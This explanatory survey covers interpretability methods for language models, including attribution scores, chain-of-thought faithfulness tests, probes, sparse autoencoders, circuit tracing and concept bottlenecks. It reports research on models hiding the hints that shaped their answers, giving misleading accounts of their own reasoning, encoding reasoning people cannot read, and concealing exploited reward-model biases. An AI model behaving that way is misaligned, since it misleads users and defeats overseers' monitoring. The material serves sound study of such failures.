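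They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the results were from an even spread. On the sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Some methods also favoured certain tokens, such as full stops over commas. Averaged over the methods, ModernBERT had as much position bias as BERT on one dataset and less on the other two, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

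This kind of bias can come from the model as well as the method. Even in a network trained on noise, the first token may really have more influence on the output. But the methods produced different patterns for the same networks, so the networks can't be the only source of the bias.

Kamp and colleagues also tested classifiers that had learned to detect causal statements. They joined three causal sentences into one text and used all six orders, so a method that always scored the same word highest would find that word equally often in the first, middle and last sentence. For BERT, the top-scoring word came slightly more often from the last sentence. ModernBERT showed less position bias overall.

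Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would not have revealed the gradient's strong preference for certain positions. On a dataset of random punctuation marks, both measures were close to zero for every method, because the classifiers had learned nothing and deleting a token hardly changed their output. Kamp and colleagues found that the methods that differed most from the others also tended to be the most biased. Agreement between methods is therefore some evidence in their favour, but not strong evidence, because methods can share a bias.

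### Why methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show that scoring methods can disagree about the same word. In one film review, the name "eastwood" scored highest of any word by gradient size, lowest by gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with praise could find evidence both for and against that suspicion.

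Attribution methods seem to disagree often. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and called the result the disagreement problem. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods rank the inputs in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. This measure misses some disagreements. For "not bad", occlusion and SHAP have a rank correlation of 1, even though they disagree about whether "bad" counts for or against the text.

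Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods make different assumptions, for example about the baseline or what it means for a word to be absent. This is a fair defence of the +2 and −0.5 for "bad". But the defence holds only when each method correctly answers some question, and guided backpropagation's maps did not depend on the network.

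Explanations can also differ because the models differ. The model *h* = −3*n* − *b* + 5*nb* gives the same label as the original two-word model to all four possible texts, and both models give "not bad" a score of 1. But SHAP gives "not" 1.5 and "bad" −0.5 in the original model, and −0.5 and 1.5 in the new one. Both sets of scores are faithful, because the two models reach the same labels by different calculations.

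Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens with real models. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model on 24 datasets, nearly all of them tables of measurements rather than text. The models' average accuracies were between 79 and 83 per cent. The study compared SHAP scores on the cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one.

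For example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rated some criminal defendants in the COMPAS data as high-risk. According to the scores, the main reason was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear model.

Thackshanaramana considers a smaller experiment the strongest evidence that the type of model is responsible. Explanations from pairs of tree-based models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while those from tree-based and linear models had a correlation of 0.37. But the tree program, XGBoost, uses no random sampling by default, so the seeds probably changed nothing and each model was compared with a copy of itself. When two neural networks of the same type agreed on a prediction, the rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5 in 34 per cent of cases. An explanation can therefore be faithful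 to the model in use and still depend on which of several equally good models a developer happened to choose.

### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. In a study of clinical trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete, meaning that its scores add up to the right total, and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

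SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

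Suppose someone wants to use the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let specificity be the lowest chance of a correct answer over all the models that rise, and sensitivity the lowest chance over all those that fall. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the model.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. For example, two models might each take a single input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first model's output always equals its input. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 at an input of 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at an input of 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But increasing the input further raises the first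 model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a model can ignore all of them except one.

The theorem needs inputs that take more than a few values, so it does not directly apply to words that are either present or absent, but the two-word model has the same problem. For "not bad", the original model and the linear model 1.5*n* − 0.5*b* both give SHAP scores of 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". Yet deleting "bad" raises the linear model's output by 0.5 and lowers the original's by 2. A word with a SHAP score of zero can also affect the output. If we change the −3 in the original formula to −2.5, SHAP gives "bad" exactly zero, although deleting the word would lower the output by 2.5.

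The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks than on specially constructed functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five datasets of tables and three of images, but none of text. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

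The theorem leaves several ways to get a reliable answer. Gradients correctly show whether an output is sensitive to a feature if the change in question is small enough, and all the common methods work on linear models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend trying the change on the model itself. If the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, *n* random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of

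1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)*ⁿ*

and will never report an effect that does not exist. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features the researchers needed about 20,000 trials. A question about a single word is much cheaper. To find out what deleting "bad" would do, we can delete it and run the model once more.

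### Shortcuts that attributions have exposed

Many practical successes of attribution methods involve finding that a model relied on irrelevant features. Bastings and colleagues list several examples from image classification, where saliency maps showed that medical classifiers relied on doctors' marks or on tags in the picture, that one classifier recognised aeroplanes by the border of the image, and that another recognised horses by a watermark. Similarly, LIME showed that a text classifier sorted newsgroup posts by words such as "Posting".

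In these cases, the scores did not have to be accurate, because developers only used them to decide where to look. A developer who sees a watermark highlighted can remove it from the picture and check whether the classifier still finds the horse. This tests the model's behaviour directly, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the saliency map. The developer still needs the map to find the watermark, because nobody would think to test every possible watermark, tag and border.

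A map that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. Sarpong and Commey note that people can manipulate attributions to show almost anything while hardly changing the model's predictions. Attribution methods also miss shortcuts that nobody has tried to hide. In Bastings and colleagues' short film reviews, a single planted token always decided BERT's label, but gradient times input failed to rank that token first in 71 per cent of the reviews.

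## Do a model's written reasons and internal activity explain it better?

Word scores can show which tokens mattered but not the rule that connects them. Current language models can write out such a rule when asked, but this explanation is also model output and is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer. Researchers test written explanations by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. They also study the network's internal activity directly.

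### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A model writes a justification after its answer, so the justification cannot affect that answer. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before answering. Each step becomes input for what follows, so the chain can help cause the answer.

The chain of reasoning may still have little effect on the answer, because the question alone may be enough to determine it. The chain can also affect the answer but leave out something that influenced the chain itself.

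Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that do well on a task. These models often produce a reasoning trace and a shorter answer for the user.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested Claude models by cutting the chain of thought short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, then checking whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without its last five steps, it didn't need them. The answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

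### Planting a hint in the question

Other experiments change the question and let the model write its own chain of thought. Young credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this approach. They added misleading clues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the positions of the correct options. The clues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the clues in their chains of thought.

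*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

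Young's own experiment works in the same way. Suppose a model chooses option C when it sees a question without a hint. The researcher asks again with a hint that points to B, which is wrong. If the model now chooses B, the case counts as influenced, and a classifier checks whether the chain acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers with an acknowledgement / all influenced answers

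This rate measures only one possible omission, and a chain of thought that mentions using the hint may still misdescribe the rest of the model's reasoning. The test also leaves out cases where the hint made the model more likely to give an answer it would have given anyway.

### Newer models, and how the judge changes the result

Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 questions, 300 from a broad test of academic knowledge and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Five hints used added text, and they changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. A sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the first position, rarely had an effect.

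Young measured acknowledgements in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the remaining chains to three other language models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
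| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because a chain can mention a hint without attributing the answer to it. For example, a chain might mention that a professor favours B, then work through some chemistry and arrive at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning depended on the professor may not. A reader would learn of the hint from such a chain but get a false account of why the model chose B.

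With Claude as judge, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent. It ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have been updated. The two figures therefore don't show that reasoning has become more faithful.

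The kind of hint can affect the measured rate of acknowledgement even more than the choice of judge. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. A word search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of answer texts. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the word counts can't establish this, since an answer can omit the hint simply because it is short.

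### When the written steps do the work

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before producing a token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit because the result becomes input for the next pass through the layers. When a problem needs more steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write some of them down to calculate the answer. It can answer 36 + 59 in a single word, but a long calculation may be impossible without written steps.

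*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines how task difficulty affects the role of the chain of thought. It inserts an error into the chain and checks whether the text that follows depends on it. If the error carries through to the answer, the written step was part of how the model reached that answer, but if the model bypasses the error, the step did not constrain what came next.

Hint experiments are a hard case for chains of thought because copying a professor's answer takes no written work, so the model can leave the professor out without making the task harder. A model is more likely to write out a complicated plan if it can't form the plan without writing. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the related argument that chains can be very informative for monitoring even when they are not fully faithful. Monitoring only requires the text to correlate with behaviour that matters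 for safety.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, people may not be able to understand that reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young also cites, showed that language models can encode reasoning in their written steps in a way that people can't interpret. A reader would then see ordinary-looking steps and miss the information the model uses.

One way to ensure that a model's answer follows from its written steps is to have a separate program carry them out. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code, and running the code produces the answer. But the method works only for questions that can be expressed as code, and it doesn't explain why the model chose that translation.

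### Probes find information that a model may not use

Internal activity can reveal influences that a model's written reasons leave out. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal numbers without changing the model. To look for sentiment, they run labelled film reviews through the model, record the numbers at one layer, and train the probe, often a linear classifier, to predict each review's label from them.

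Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained such a probe on features extracted from one layer of GPT-2 Small. The probe labelled 76 per cent of review sentences correctly, compared with 63 per cent for a simple classifier based on sentiment words. The layer therefore contains information about sentiment beyond what a list of good and bad words provides.

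A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose the program for our two-word model, *f* = −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb*, also computes *c* = *n* + *b*, the number of words in the text, and then multiplies *c* by zero in its last step. A probe could read the length of the text from *c* without error, but changing *c* would never change the score. A complicated probe might even compute a property that the model does not.

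### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders search for properties without anyone having to specify them in advance. They are meant to solve the problem that single neurons, the individual units inside a network, are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain the idea behind the method, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has numbers in a list, because each feature is a direction, or a particular pattern across the whole list, and only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rewriting the list as a weighted sum:

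*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Each *d* is a learned direction, and each *z* is the strength of one feature and is usually zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty favours descriptions with few active features. For a small Gemma model, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 features and allowed about 80 to 320 to be active at a time.

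Suppose the autoencoder has to reproduce the list (3, 4). It could use 3 units of the direction (1, 0) and 4 units of the direction (0, 1), or 5 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both reproduce the list exactly, but the penalty, which is the sum of the units, is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the second. If the network stored two separate features, the autoencoder would replace them with one that the network doesn't use.

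Researchers or a language model can name a feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The name "kind words about people" is therefore a guess about when the feature is active, and doesn't describe how the feature affects the output.

### Trained features against partly random ones

Korznikov and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data. They created lists of 100 numbers by mixing 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each list. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the lists. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

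With real language models, nobody knows the true features, so they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder was random. One version kept the random directions it started with, another kept a random rule for when each feature becomes active, and a third could move its directions only a limited distance from their random starting points. They summarise the results as follows:

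| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a feature's label whether a text activates it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from a feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, for example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still describe Parisians as speaking French. The random results are good partly because there are tens of thousands of features, so some will match a concept by chance.

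The third version, "soft-frozen", was less random than its name suggests, because its directions could change as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its start, so it can learn a good deal. Completely fixed random directions did worse, reproducing 58 per cent of the variation and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues say their results reveal a problem with the current tests rather than with sparse autoencoders themselves. A developer who reports that features have sensible labels has not yet shown that the model works by using those features.

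### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Features at one layer don't show how a model gets from its input to its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method that connects features across layers. It has five steps:

1. Train a transcoder, which imitates the feed-forward steps of the model using features that are mostly inactive. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest one had 30 million features.
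2. Run the original model on one prompt and copy its attention weights. Wherever the transcoder's numbers differ from the model's, add an error term to make up the difference.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output. With the attention weights fixed, these contributions add up as in a linear model.
4. Remove weak connections, then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
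5. Change the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted.

The transcoder and its fixed attention weights form a surrogate for the model on one prompt, as in LIME. LIME's surrogate imitates only the model's output, while this one is also meant to imitate its intermediate steps.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught at school.

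The trace showed a different calculation, in which two paths run in parallel. One path estimates the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5", much as people remember that 6 and 9 make 15. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

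The written explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9. But the trace contains no carried 1 or separate sum of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the longer prompt that asked for an explanation and found the same features behind the answer. In their account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shaped its method of adding in a different way. The explanation would convince almost anyone, because the school method also gives 95.

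Ameisen and colleagues tested the trace by reversing the activity of individual features in the original model. When they reversed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the tens digit but ended in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the feature for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiment is better evidence that the two paths are separate than it is for any precise rule for combining them.

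### What interventions add

Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit traces are all post-hoc methods, and looking inside a network does not automatically make them more faithful than a saliency map. Interventions add a prediction about the original model that can be tested and found wrong. In the two-word model with the unused word count *c*, a probe finds *c*, but changing it has no effect on the output.

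Lindsey and colleagues checked a two-step inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing the model's internal features. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, the Dallas features activate Texas features, which help produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model wrote "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, although the trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

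The addition features also affect predictions outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. The journal's volumes are counted from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

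The same tools can distinguish a faithful chain of thought from an unfaithful one. For one prompt, the trace showed the model calculating the square root of 0.64 as its chain described. Another prompt required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, and included a person's suggested final result of 4. The model worked backwards from that result. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, it divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the chain consistently ended at the new number, but the same change to the square-root prompt did not affect the answer.

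Anyone can repeat the last check by changing the prompt, without access to the model's internals. The trace also shows how the model got from the suggestion to the false cosine, but not why it used the suggestion.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Reversing a feature's activity can put the network in a state that no real text produces, just as deleting words can create unnatural input. The procedure also builds in some agreement with a trace, because the researchers hold certain internal numbers at the values they predict. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence because this built-in agreement does not affect them.

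### What a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those prompts. Even in these examples, the traces cover only a small part of what the model did. Pruning a trace typically removes nine tenths of its features and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the trace explained.

The transcoder is also inaccurate. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent on a normalised scale. The error terms make the replacement's output match the model's exactly, but they have no labels and no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malicious software with odd spellings and scrambled capitals. Almost everything active on the misspelled words was an error term, and the trace could not show what led the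 model to refuse.

Because tracing holds the attention weights fixed, a trace shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The trace attributed the answer "B" to the presence of "B" in the prompt, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Hint experiments usually use multiple-choice questions, so tracing may reveal least about the kind of prompt most often used to test written reasons.

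A trace can also match a model's behaviour but misrepresent the steps that produced it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose steps are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of direct connections, which the usual penalties for active features can encourage. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible case from a language model. A simpler transcoder, trained separately on each layer, showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

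They also compared the effects of changing features in the surrogate and in the original model. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. Explanations with many steps therefore need more checking than short ones.

Outsiders can repeat this work on models with published weights. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, with software that supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

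### SHAP scores for internal features

Attribution methods can score internal features instead of words. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP scores for features in GPT-2 Small predict the effects of changing those features. They selected 116 sparse autoencoder features and calculated each one's average SHAP score for the sentiment probe. They then increased each feature's activity in the language model and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

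With the linear probe, the size of the scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. With signs included, the correlation was −0.054, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scores partly indicated which features mattered, but not whether those features pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful".

The way the scores were averaged can explain much of this failure. For a linear probe, the average SHAP score of a feature is

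weight × (average activity in the test sentences − average activity in the reference sentences)

Both sets of sentences came from the same collection of film reviews, so the two averages should be close and the sign of their difference is largely accidental. If a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.30 in the reference sentences, its score is +0.02 when its average in the test sentences is 0.31 and −0.02 when it is 0.29. The probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

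SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging, but they still tracked the direction of the effects poorly. For the linear probe, the correlation was only 0.144 among the features active in a sentence. Xie and Al-Moubayed also trained a small neural network as a probe. For that probe, scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated fairly well with one another (0.42 to 0.80), but none correlated reliably with the direction of the effects.

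The scores were better at detecting added sentiment than removed sentiment. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores distinguished features whose activity had changed from others with a success rate of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, the rate was 0.520.

The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and some of its results changed when the researchers drew smaller random samples of features. SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed the language model, so a mismatch between the two can come from either the scores or the probe.

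### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish system cards to report what a new model can do and how they tested its safety. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic says it experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles to investigate the model's behaviour. Circuit tracing produces attribution graphs, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. An oracle's answers are also written reasons, so they need the same checks as other written reasons.

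The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, has a section on white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, and another on ruling out encoded content in the model's reasoning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, the researchers looked at features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" and used gradients to estimate which ones affected the behaviour. Labels and gradients can help researchers decide where to investigate, but a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might also be active when a text merely discusses suspicion.

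In an earlier experiment, Lindsey and colleagues audited a model trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores outputs during training. The researchers who trained it had also penalised it for mentioning those biases, so asking it about them was unlikely to help. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 dialogues, but in only one of 100 when they removed the dialogue format. One bias favoured adding a verse about the poem itself to any poem the model wrote. Suppressing the features related to the biases reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

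In that case, the researchers knew what to look for. Auditors of a new model don't have that knowledge, and the trace may miss the relevant computation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore say that finding no problem is only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

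## Can a language model be interpretable by design, and at what cost?

Rudin argues against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions, to avoid the uncertainty of post-hoc tools. She gives three main reasons: a perfect explanation would make the opaque model unnecessary, nobody can rely on an imperfect explanation, and interpretable models are often just as accurate.

### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

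Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal that model, and people could use the explanation alone. Any explanation that people need alongside an opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

This is true of explanations that are themselves models, such as a decision tree that imitates a neural network, but not of answers to narrower questions, which can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, in the two-word model, *f* = −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb*, deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score by 2. That statement is entirely correct, but nobody could use it in place of the model.

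### Can people trust an explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time?

A surrogate that agrees with the original model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell whether a particular explanation is correct can't trust the explanation or the model.

Anyone with access to both models can check whether their outputs differ by running them on the same case. It is harder to tell whether they produce the same output for different reasons, and Rudin considers this problem more important. For example, a model might predict new arrests from age and criminal history without using race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. Explanations based on the surrogate would then wrongly attribute those predictions to race.

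Even complete agreement on outputs wouldn't show that two models work the same way, since the two-word model and its variant −3*n* − *b* + 5*nb* give the same labels by different calculations.

Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, is weaker. A company can measure how often a spam filter is right without explaining any of its decisions. If the filter is usually right, the company has some reason to trust it, at least for messages like those in the test.

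### Is the loss of accuracy a myth?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. One chart she criticises, from the US defence research agency DARPA, shows a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but it has no units and isn't based on data.

Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about its origin. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple ones with a few meaningful features.

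The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past crimes. Text has no such columns, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, for example, a classifier based on sentiment words was clearly less accurate than one that used GPT-2's internal numbers. The New York data included free-text repair tickets, but the team could construct features for its single, narrow question, whereas a chat model has to continue almost any text.

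For a narrow task such as sorting complaints by department, it makes sense to try a readable model first. Rudin's evidence doesn't show what a general language model would lose by being interpretable. Rudin describes a spectrum from models that people can understand completely to models with only light constraints. Most designs for language are near the lightly constrained end, where people can follow one step but not the rest.

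### Predicting from selected words alone

One design uses two networks. The first processes the whole text and selects a few words, called the rationale. The second predicts the label from those words alone. Given "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", the first might select "unfulfilling", and the second might then predict "negative" from that word. Unlike the highlighted words in a saliency map, the rationale is guaranteed to be the second network's entire input.

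But the first network processes the whole text, so its choice of words can covertly signal the label to the second. If developers train the two networks together and reward only correct labels, the first could select a comma for negative reviews and a full stop for positive ones, and the second could learn this code. Requiring short rationales wouldn't prevent this, because two labels need only two signals and there are 45 ways to select two words out of ten. The code can also use sensible-looking words, such as "drama" for negative and "suspense" for positive.

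Training the networks separately makes such a code less likely, but the selection still depends on the first network's entire input. The second network also remains opaque. If the rationale is "not bad", a reader knows that the second network received both words but not how it combined them.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck passes information through units that each stand for a named concept, instead of through selected words. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present, and another computes the output from those estimates. For example, a review classifier might estimate "good acting" at 0.9 and "dull plot" at 0.8, then compute 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.6 and label the review negative. A reader who disagrees about the plot can set that estimate to 0, which changes the score to 1.8.

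Most evidence about how much accuracy models lose by being interpretable by design comes from images. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that several bottleneck models classified between 64 and 78 per cent of bird photographs correctly, compared with 92 per cent for an opaque network. On another set of animal photographs, the bottleneck models got 82 to 89 per cent and the opaque network 89 per cent. The loss therefore varies greatly with the task, and presumably with how well the chosen concepts capture what the labels depend on.

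A bottleneck can also be accurate for the wrong reason if a unit carries information that its name doesn't cover, a problem called concept leakage. If "dull plot" is 0.80 for dramas and 0.81 for comedies, the next step can learn to use that difference to infer the genre. Margeloiu and colleagues, cited by Galliamov and colleagues, found that units tend to carry more extra information when developers train the two parts together rather than independently. Galliamov and colleagues penalise how much the concept units reveal about the input, which raised accuracy on the birds from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent in one standard design.

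A model can keep most of its accuracy even when its concepts are meaningless. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) added concept layers to already trained image networks and found that random "concepts" could achieve competitive accuracy. Given enough random combinations of the network's internal numbers, the next step can recover the original numbers.

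Suppose a network reduces each text to two numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes the score 2*a* − *b*. If we define "humour" as *a* + *b* and "pace" as *a* − *b*, we can write the same score as 0.5 × humour + 1.5 × pace. This formula gives the right score for every text and looks like an explanation, but we made up the names. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts in a bottleneck mean what their names suggest.

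### Training with masked words and sparse weights

Hase and colleagues proposed another approach, masking words during training so that deleting a word later is a fairer test of its importance. Researchers had already done this in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, before *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a model's main training. Masking makes text with deleted words less unfamiliar to the model, but it doesn't deal with the joint effects of words, such as "not" and "bad".

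In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small transformers trained with nearly all of their weights forced to zero. Each unit in these sparse models takes input from only a few others, which makes it easier to trace. The researchers isolated small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Training this way simplifies the computation itself, which a concept bottleneck doesn't do. But the units aren't labeled, so people still have to work out what each one does after training. Sparse transformers also need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability.

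### Steerling-8B and its five conditions

Madsen, Ismail and their colleagues at the company Guide Labs combined masked training with a concept layer in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They say earlier designs of this kind were substantially smaller and had far fewer concepts. Steerling generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts as all mask tokens, and the model fills them in one at a time, always choosing the position where its confidence is highest.

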